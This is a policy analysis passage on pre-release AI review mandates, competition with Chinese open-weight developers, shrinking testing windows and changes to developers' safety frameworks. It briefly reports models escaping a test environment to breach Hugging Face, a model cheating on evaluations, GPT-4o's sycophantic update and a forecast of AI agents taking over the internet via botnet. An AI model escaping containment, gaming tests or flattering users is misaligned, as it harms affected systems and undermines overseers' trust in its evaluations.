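The June order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up the classified test and design the voluntary process. The framework that followed in August remained unpublished. A developer can't easily plan its testing around unpublished rules, and its rivals can't check whether they are treated the same. Also in August, ARI described the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

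A blocked Senate bill would have provided for 45 days of access, halfway between the 30 days in the June order and the 60 that Amodei later suggested as the minimum wait before a model could improve its successors. At the pace Chilson described, 45 days would put about three models under examination at once. If a law made the same wait compulsory for every developer, none would fall behind competitors by cooperating, as they could under the voluntary order. But with access alone, developers still wouldn't know what result would satisfy the government.

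### Published rules or case-by-case judgment

Both sides of this debate can cite the directive against Anthropic. Brown concludes that a power to block releases will always invite political favouritism, and thinks it naive to expect Congress to write neutral rules for it. Anthropic, which had just had such a power used against it, responded that the government should have it, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

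Brown's warning applies to any statute that leaves officials much discretion. But refusing to pass one didn't keep the government out of release decisions in 2026. Ten days after an order disclaimed licensing, officials used export controls to force a model off the market. Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued in May that, without a settled process, a frightened government would improvise one in a crisis. A new statute would remove this danger only if Congress also limited export-control powers, because officials could otherwise still use them when the new process seemed slow.

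Clear rules also have a drawback, because the more precisely a law lists the grounds for blocking a release, the less an authority can do about a danger that isn't on the list. Lifland supports giving the government blocking power but thinks contested judgment calls are hard to avoid, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak. Anthropic's list of violations moves some of those judgments from the agency to the evaluator, who must decide what counts as a significant risk. ARI accepts more official discretion in an emergency but would require the government to defend its decision in court within days.

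The disagreement is therefore partly about how good the tests are. If experts could agree on what makes a model too dangerous, a published threshold would leave officials little room for favouritism. Until they can, a law can more easily set the procedure for decisions than define which models are too dangerous. It can require the government to give reasons, use the same tests for comparable models, and decide by a deadline.

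Some secrecy is defensible, because if the NSA published its test questions, developers could train on them and attackers might learn something useful. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish who must take the test, how long it lasts, what score triggers a delay and how to appeal. If that score might reveal something about national capabilities, the government could withhold it too and have judges or outside experts with security clearance check that officials apply it consistently.

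Whether companies face a known test or an unpredictable official also affects competition. A company can prepare for a known test, and the time it spends on repairs improves its chance of passing. If the decision rests with an unpredictable official, the company may get a better return from lobbying, or may launch quickly before anyone objects.

### Harm before release

A rule that applies at release can come too late. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test and the models got out of the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. No release decision was involved, so the power to block a release would have made no difference.

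The breach happened during the kind of testing a process mandate is meant to encourage. Testing dangerous abilities means giving a model the chance to use them, so a law that requires more thorough tests but not secure places to run them could increase the danger.

Amodei took the breach as a warning that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Downes (2026), who quotes him in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubts that Amodei's proposals would address the danger. The forecast is speculative, but it doesn't depend on public access to the models.

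Anthropic's June framework, written before the breach, only partly covers internal use. Risk reports would have to include internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones, but the blocking power applies to deployed models. The duty to report incidents might not have covered the breach either, because a break-in at another company's servers doesn't clearly fit any of the listed incident types. These are a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of deception by a model.

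ARI counts internal use as deployment, so its standards and emergency orders would apply before a model reached customers. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, and report any material change within four business days. The quarterly reports would include how much computing power goes to autonomous work and what share of the results a human checks. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing whole companies because a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it.

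The November outline would apply even earlier, with a waiting period for testers to examine a new model before the company used it to build the next one. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that every small improvement triggers a new wait. If the law covered only significant jumps in capability, a company could avoid much of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

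AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further, proposing as its simplest option a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A pause would avoid arguments over whether a particular model was safe enough, but it would stop careful developers as well as careless ones.

Rules on internal use are harder to enforce than rules on releases. Customers and competitors notice when a company launches a model, but they can't see when its engineers start using a new checkpoint to write code or run experiments. An authority would need regular access to computing records and to people inside the company, which is much of the argument for embedded evaluators. It would also have to distinguish ordinary research from a dangerous advance, often before the model had been fully tested, and a mistaken block could also delay safety work. Anthropic's voluntary version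 of the waiting period deals with that last problem by letting staff use the new model for safety and security research from the first day.

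## The case against slowing releases by law, and the problem of rivals it does not reach

A person can think testing is useful and still oppose a law that slows releases. Opponents argue that a country that makes its developers wait goes without the benefits of their models in the meantime and loses ground to countries that don't. The Trump administration is the most prominent proponent of this view, even though it forced Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

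### The opponents' case

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed a coordinated slowdown (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, 2026). Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). He had given a similar reason for postponing his executive order in May.

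Other opponents stress that the rules bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many of their statements to argue against them. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, David Sacks wrote that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The worry extends beyond Republicans and opponents of regulation. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

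The simplest objection to delaying a release is that people get its benefits later, including the security benefits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received them. If attackers have a tool like that, holding back a better model could leave defenders worse off.

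A law can reduce this drawback by allowing selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But a developer or agency is unlikely to select a small hospital or a volunteer software project, so some of the drawback remains.

In one version of the argument that a lead over China is itself good for safety, the leading country can deter its rivals and set the rules. That depends on which models its government can use, and delaying public release doesn't keep a model from the government. The 2026 orders would have given agencies access before anyone else. The argument is stronger against laws that slow training or internal use, as Amodei's November outline would.

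In the other version, a developer that is far ahead can spend a few weeks on tests without being overtaken. The leader behaves this way in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when every team's capability is public. But the lead improves safety only if the developer uses some of that time to take more care, which a review law would require.

That leaves the objection that the law misses some rivals altogether. Its force depends on how far behind those rivals are.

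### How far behind the rivals are

The hardest rivals for an American law to reach are Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a common index and the day its weights became public. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind. The gap had grown to 93 days by December 3 because no better open-weight model had appeared.

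A law could make American developers wait longer before each release while Chinese developers kept to their own schedules. The table shows the gaps Raschka measured at release, minus that extra wait.

| Chinese open-weight model | Days behind at release | After 30 extra days | After 90 extra days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 100 | 40 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 65 | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | 34 | −26 |

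A 30-day wait would have left the American models first in every case. A 90-day wait would have let K3.1 Pro come out 26 days before the closed model it matched. These figures probably overstate the loss, because developers already spend weeks on review, so a 30-day rule would add less than 30 days. But Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro 12 days before it published the weights, so paying customers had an alternative 52 days after the closed model came out.

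The subtraction also assumes that Chinese developers don't depend on American releases. Mowshowitz judges Kimi K3 to be "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3*, meaning its developer trained it partly on the output of stronger models. A developer that learns from its rivals' released models has to wait for those releases. If half of a 30-day delay were passed on to Chinese developers, the gap would shrink by 15 days.

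A fixed wait before release also doesn't add up from one model to the next if the company can train the next model during the wait. With a 30-day wait, the fourth model comes out 30 days late, just like the first. If the company can't start on the next model until the wait ends, the fourth comes out 120 days late. This is another reason a rule on releases reduces the lead less than a rule on development does.

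Other estimates of the gap vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which suggests that public scores overstate how capable open models are. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) cites an index on which K3.1 Pro scored 55, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 but two points above the flagships of Anthropic's Fable line, OpenAI and Google, so for some customers there may be no gap left.

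A model's dangerous abilities can lag further behind the leading models than its general abilities do. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of attacks on browser software, it never gained full control in 41 tries, while the best models did so in about 20. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

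### How much of the effect survives

In the earlier worked example, two developers each earn 4 if both are careful and 0 if both rush. Suppose a third developer, whom the law doesn't cover, always rushes and takes y in sales from each careful developer during the wait. Under the law, each of the two then earns 4 − y. They still gain from the law unless y reaches 4, which would be most of their sales.

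However, the law becomes harder to enforce. The expected penalty for rushing must now exceed 1.5 + y instead of 1.5, because a developer that rushes also keeps the customers it would have lost to the outsider. The earlier penalty of 2 is enough only if y is below 0.5.

When the lead is large, y is close to zero because the outsider has nothing comparable to sell before the review ends. Most of the pressure to rush then comes from other American developers, and a national law can bind all of them. The three American flagship models in Willison's comparison were tied at 53, so this pressure is probably strong.

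When the lead over rivals is small, customers can easily switch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that either a closed or an open model will do for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. A long mandatory wait could then cost careful developers a lot of business. It could also make the public less safe by moving customers to models with weaker safeguards, a harm that the example leaves out.

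The effect of the extra wait depends mainly on whether it is shorter than the lead over China. By Raschka's figures, a few weeks of extra review is shorter than the lead, but three months may not be. A wait fixed by statute could become too long if the lead narrows, so a legislature worried about China might let the regulator adjust it. But that would give companies a reason to exaggerate how close China is.

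### Rivals that sell into the regulated market

A country can regulate foreign developers by making review a condition of selling there. The EU's AI Act does this for companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. A Chinese company that wanted European customers would have to meet the same duties as an American one.

Whether this makes the foreign company careful depends on how much it needs those customers. In the worked example, a developer that rushes while its rival is careful earns 8 in sales and bears 2.5 of the expected harm. If it has to give up the regulated market, a share f of all sales, it nets 8(1 − f) − 2.5. Being careful nets 4, which is better once f exceeds about 19%. The United States or the EU might well account for that much of the sales of a company with global ambitions.

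This assumes that the foreign company bears some of the harm it causes. If it doesn't, it can launch early elsewhere and bring a reviewed version to the regulated market later. Domestic developers would then compete on equal terms at home, but would still face a rival that launches early abroad.

A company can also refuse to enter the market. According to Abiri, Altman warned in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules were too burdensome. OpenAI stayed, but a developer with few European customers might leave.

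Open weights are the largest gap in this approach. A regulator can set conditions for the cloud companies that host a model and the businesses that use it, but it can't do much about someone who downloads the files and runs them privately. Those users include the people whom safeguards against misuse are meant to stop. Banning open weights would also hurt domestic developers, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. American open-weight developers are easier to regulate, since a law can require them to review their models before publishing them. The best of their models, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out in December.

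### Restraint outside the law

Some developers that American law doesn't reach still choose to limit what their models can do. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training because it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

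Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57 percentage points over Kimi K3. The cuts reduced that gain by about a sixth, leaving the new model at 81%. That score also suggests that the AISI and CAISI results for Kimi K3 understate what open-weight models can do now.

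Moonshot promised only not to go beyond the frontier, so it can let its models get better at hacking as other developers' models do. Its Chinese competitors don't have to follow, and by Moonshot's count DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. Anyone can also modify downloaded weights, so a skilled user might be able to train some of the missing ability back in. Still, Moonshot gave up performance it could have advertised, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese developers will exploit every American delay.

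China also regulates AI. Abiri points out that public generative AI services there have needed a security assessment since July 2023, and that the process delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. Later models often cleared it within weeks. The rules are partly about political content, so they are a poor substitute for testing whether a model can help with weapons. The export controls China proposed in October 2026 address dangerous capabilities more directly. AsiaOne reports that they would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. If the final rules count publishing weights as an export, they could cover some of the models that American law can't reach.

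### Abiri's reply to deregulation

Abiri calls the opponents' position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating will last, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and being first makes a country safer.

He cites the narrowing gap between the best American and Chinese models as evidence that a lead would not last. On a popular ranking, the gap fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Ideas spread through published research, open models and people changing jobs, and Chinese developers learned to do more with fewer chips. He argues that if rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safeguards takes on permanent risk for a temporary advantage.

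The later figures only partly support Abiri. Chinese developers kept catching up with old American models, but American developers kept releasing new ones, so a gap of a few months has persisted. The gap could also become more valuable if AI speeds up research. Mowshowitz writes that the lag has shortened but "the months are denser now". Abiri's evidence also helps his opponents in one respect, because the faster rivals catch up, the less a careful country can delay before it loses its lead.

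He responds to the concern about delay by arguing that well-designed rules can speed companies up. The median time the US drug regulator took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced user fees and later reforms. A British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut authorisation times by 40%. But both examples compare a slow review with a faster one, so they don't show that review is faster than no review. They do suggest that funding the regulator and setting deadlines would keep delays down.

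This answer is also hard to reconcile with the case for a common rule. If a law doesn't delay releases, it can't have given developers more time for review, unless it made the rest of their work more efficient. Supporters are better off admitting that the law causes some delay and arguing that the delay is worth it.

Abiri's strongest answer is that a model released without safeguards can help a country's enemies as easily as its citizens. He worries most about disinformation and cyberattacks now, biological weapons soon, and systems nobody can control later. Some of these dangers don't depend on what China does. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a larger lead over Moonshot wouldn't have prevented that. Review can reduce the risk from a country's own models even if foreign ones are just as dangerous. It is less useful against misuse once an equally capable open model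 is available, although the delay gives defenders time to fix flaws.

His remedies for disinformation, such as labelling the origin of images and making platforms disclose how they rank posts, have little to do with pre-release review. His argument there supports regulation in general more than it supports a process mandate.

### Common limits with China

If the United States and China each bound their own developers, neither would have to worry as much about the other's. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that China promotes cooperation on AI but rejects treating AI governance as a contest to keep China from winning. Abiri reads earlier Chinese statements as opposing any enforceable ceiling on China's progress, and notes that American officials have been just as wary of binding limits.

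The US and Chinese governments discussed AI again in 2026. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, Axios reported that Washington had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

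None of this limits any developer yet. The incident channel could still matter, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model restraint lasts only if each side can quickly detect when the other speeds up. But a government would more readily use such a channel to report an accident than a secret training run. Limits would have to be verified, for example through inspections or monitoring of large data centres, and neither government has agreed to that.

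A narrow agreement looks more achievable than a general slowdown. Both governments are worried about AI-assisted hacking, and Moonshot's cuts show that a developer can withhold some hacking ability and still sell a competitive model. The two countries could agree to test open-weight models for cyber abilities before publication and compare the results. This would cover open-weight releases, which market-access rules handle worst, and outsiders could check compliance by testing the published weights.

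### What evidence would settle it

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 could show how much rivals outside the law matter, because its customers had to go elsewhere. If most went to OpenAI or Google, a national law would remove most of the pressure to rush, but if many went to Chinese open-weight models, the case against such a law would be much stronger. Anthropic and the cloud companies probably have the figures, but they haven't published them.

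Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run is another test of how much Chinese developers depend on American models. If Chinese developers keep improving at the same rate while the leaders slow down, each day of delay shortens the United States' lead by about a day. If they slow down too, they depend on American models more than opponents of a legal slowdown assume. One company's delay may be too small to show clearly which is happening, especially if OpenAI and Google don't slow down.

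The most useful figure for public safety would be how far open models lag behind closed ones in dangerous abilities, measured after testers have tried to remove an open model's safeguards and restore any abilities its developer removed. If the lag is a year, careful review of closed models protects the public from misuse for a year. If it is 64 days, that protection is brief, and the case for review depends more on preventing accidents and loss of control at the leading companies.

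## Does competition in fact shorten pre-release review?

Competition probably shortens review at some companies and for some models, but public evidence doesn't show how often or by how much. Testers have complained of shrinking deadlines, and OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their safety frameworks to take rivals into account. Yet the few published figures on testing time show no steady decline, and both companies have also held models back while competitors were close behind.

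### What testers report, and what the dates show

The best-known evidence is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). It reported that testers had six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, but only days with o3, as summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Its sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

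Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person familiar with o3's testing, who called the new pace "reckless" and said of the company, "they want it out faster". This person blamed growing demand, which isn't quite the same as competition, since a company with no rivals would also want to meet demand sooner. Someone who knew about GPT-4's testing said that dangerous capabilities were discovered two months into it, so a three-week review run the same way would have missed them.

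The contrast between six months and a few days is less clear than it seems. According to miclchen, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before the launch but never disclosed how long each had access. The six months may therefore describe the whole programme rather than any one tester's work. Nor did every later tester have only days, since METR had about three weeks with o3. GPT-4 is also an awkward baseline because OpenAI tested it before most of today's rivals had a chatbot on the market. That timing fits the claim that competition shortens review, but much else has changed since then.

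A fairer comparison follows the same tester over several releases, as in these figures miclchen collected for METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Model and release date | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (15 days by OpenAI's count) |
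| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks, then fell to two. AISI's time with Anthropic's models dropped sharply at the last release. Nine releases are too few to establish a trend, but they don't show reviews getting steadily shorter.

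All of these periods fall short of the EU code's 20 business days, whichever way they are moving. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Testers can probably also learn less in a week in 2026 than they could in 2024, because newer models can attempt much longer tasks.

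The complaints resumed in July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios names neither the testers nor the models, so readers can't check the testers' accounts against published dates.

### Other reasons for a short review

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had automated many of its tests. The Decoder reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at the company, thought it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A shorter review isn't necessarily worse if software does more of the work. But in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, OpenAI said it had built automated tests to keep up with a "faster cadence" of improvements. If rivals drive that cadence, competition is partly why OpenAI automated its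 tests.

Models may also need less testing if each one changes less from the last. OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Suppose a company used to release one model a year after 26 weeks of testing, and now releases six after three weeks each. Testing per model has fallen by almost 90%, but the yearly total has fallen only from 26 weeks to 18. The danger is that six small changes add up to a large one that nobody has examined as a whole.

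Some testers run out of computing power before they run out of time. Axios found that they often share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap that prevents large tests. Good tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that building a harder cybersecurity test responsibly would mean buying information about unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A developer could give testers more computing power, but only by taking it from customers or from its next model. A company with close rivals will be more reluctant to do that, so this explanation also depends partly on competition.

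Some problems with longer or deeper pre-release review would exist even for a developer with no rivals. Charnock and colleagues point out that a longer review takes more of the developer's staff time and that deeper access could leak trade secrets. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that testers study a different version from the one released.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says outside testers get short deadlines because they depend on companies to give them access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. If he is correct, a legal right of access would get testers more time even if competition had little to do with the short deadlines.

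More time also won't make a test reliable if the model can cheat on it. Another week of the same tests would not have given METR a reliable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A launch that went wrong for other reasons

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the review failed, and does not attribute the failure to rivals or a lack of time.

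OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests the company used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the favourable results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

Competition may have contributed indirectly, though this is an inference. A company competing for users has a strong reason to give them what they like, and the update's training rewarded the model for responses that users had rated with a thumbs-up. OpenAI suspects that this weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Extra weeks of the same tests would probably have produced the same reassuring results. OpenAI's remedy was to give its testers' objections more weight. It promised to treat problems such as deception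 and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to loosen its safeguards ("we may adjust our requirements") if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's.

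The clause concerns safeguards rather than testing time, and it describes what OpenAI might do under pressure, not something it has done. OpenAI would have to announce any change, so the clause would be hard to use quietly. It also may not last, because OpenAI is changing the framework that contains it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite began in August 2026 as OpenAI's models approached the highest danger thresholds.

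Anthropic went further and withdrew a promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

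The policy attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If a careful company paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Here a leading developer weakened a safety commitment and named competition as a reason. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. Its announcement, Anthropic (2026), gives other reasons: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had lost interest in safety rules, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. The problems with tests and safeguards would have made the old promise hard to keep even without rivals. A critic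 could fairly answer that a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing puts it at a disadvantage.

Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help with dangerous biology. In the announcement, it reports that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The slowest and most informative tests therefore lag behind the industry's releases, including Anthropic's own.

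Anthropic also kept a set of commitments that depend on what competitors do. It will aim to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is close to what one would expect if the case for a common rule is right.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might provide a little of that confidence without a law. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The accord carries no penalties, so a company that wanted more time for review would still have to trust its rivals to take it too.

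### A race in the laboratory

Researchers can more easily study volunteers than AI companies to learn whether people take more risks when a rival does. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, 44% of them from South Africa. Each played a company competing with one other player to develop a technology.

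In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development 1.5. Unsafe development also paid more immediately, as this table of a player's earnings per round shows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100, and players who tied for first shared it. But any of these players could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

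Players were strongly tempted to be unsafe even when the risk was 90%. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe tie and earn 9 + 50 = 59 each. If one of them is unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, for a total of 8 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4. The chance of a setback is 90% × 1/9 = 10%, so the expected payoff is about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and that a player's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, so those findings are more tentative than the results of a planned test.

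The most robust pattern was that players responded to their rival's last choice. When the race was level and a player had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. When both had just been safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice.

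The effect of falling behind is fragile, despite the paper's title. It is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). It also depends on what the player did last. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates imply that being ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely.

The experiment can't show that competition causes carelessness, because it had no comparison group of players without rivals. A tiny lead also won the entire prize, which is more extreme than a market where several AI companies sell similar models. The players risked only their own earnings, while an AI company can harm strangers and has employees, customers and courts to worry about. The way players responded to their rivals is probably the result that best applies to AI companies, since developers watch one another closely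 and both OpenAI and Anthropic have written a version of that response into their policies.

### Companies that waited

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few conversations, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. There is some evidence of imitation. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added similar filters for biological weapons.

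A rival can copy a document or a filter with fairly little effort, but copying a six-week delay means releasing six weeks later. The strategy also has a tension that Amodei acknowledges: a company has the most influence on others when it leads, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Still, developers have sometimes accepted costly delays. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding security flaws. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company waited until June to release a model of that class to the public, with safeguards that Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, called "deliberately more conservative".

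In August, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release. It also postponed its largest planned run of that kind, which it restarted on August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

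That pause may not have been entirely voluntary. It followed an embarrassing accident, and OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level. By then, California law required the company to follow its framework. The pause may therefore be evidence that a process mandate works, though OpenAI might well have stopped without one.

The delay Anthropic announced in November is harder to explain away. Amodei said the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, but it continued smaller experiments.

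The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is at most half a day for each week of delay, presumably because Anthropic's research continues and its competitors don't stop. The estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic's staff could fix in those six weeks, which may matter more for the safety of its own models. But it suggests that a single company can give itself more time for review without giving the rest of the world much more time to prepare.

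These cases rule out the strongest version of the premise, that competition makes any delay impossible. They are weaker evidence about ordinary releases, because both companies were at or near the front, where waiting is less commercially risky, and because companies announce delays much more readily than skipped tests. Moonshot, which trails them, gave up some of its model's hacking ability, so restraint isn't confined to leaders, but as far as outsiders know, it didn't delay a release for review.

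### The records that would settle it

Developers could answer most of this question from their own records. For each model, they would need to disclose when a nearly final version was ready, when each team of testers received it, and how many hours and how much computing power the testers used. They would also need to disclose which planned tests they dropped and why, and when managers set or moved the launch date. Published figures contain little of this. As miclchen warns, access seven days before a launch doesn't mean seven days of testing.

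Those records would help separate the explanations. If automation explains the shorter reviews, the time saved should come from tests that software can run, while trials with human volunteers should take as long as before. If models are improving in smaller steps, only minor upgrades should get brief reviews. If computing power is short, testers should have to wait for it even when no launch is near. If competition is the cause, reviews of major models should get shorter too, mostly when a rival is about to launch.

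Surprise launches would be especially useful evidence. Suppose a competitor unexpectedly releases a strong model while a company is halfway through reviewing its own. If the company moves its launch forward and drops tests it had scheduled, competition is the most likely cause. If it keeps to its schedule through a dozen such launches, the claim that competition shortens review looks much weaker. Frontier developers release models so often that a few years of records might contain enough cases to test this.

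The reasons for dropping a test would matter as well as the dates. Once a rival has released a model with a dangerous ability, withholding another model with the same ability protects the public less, so a company might reasonably drop its test for that ability. That reasoning would not justify dropping a test of whether the company's own model obeys instructions. Companies are unlikely to publish their reasons voluntarily, but a process mandate could require them to record why they dropped each test and show the record to a regulator.

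## What AI laws that mandate process require, and what has changed under them

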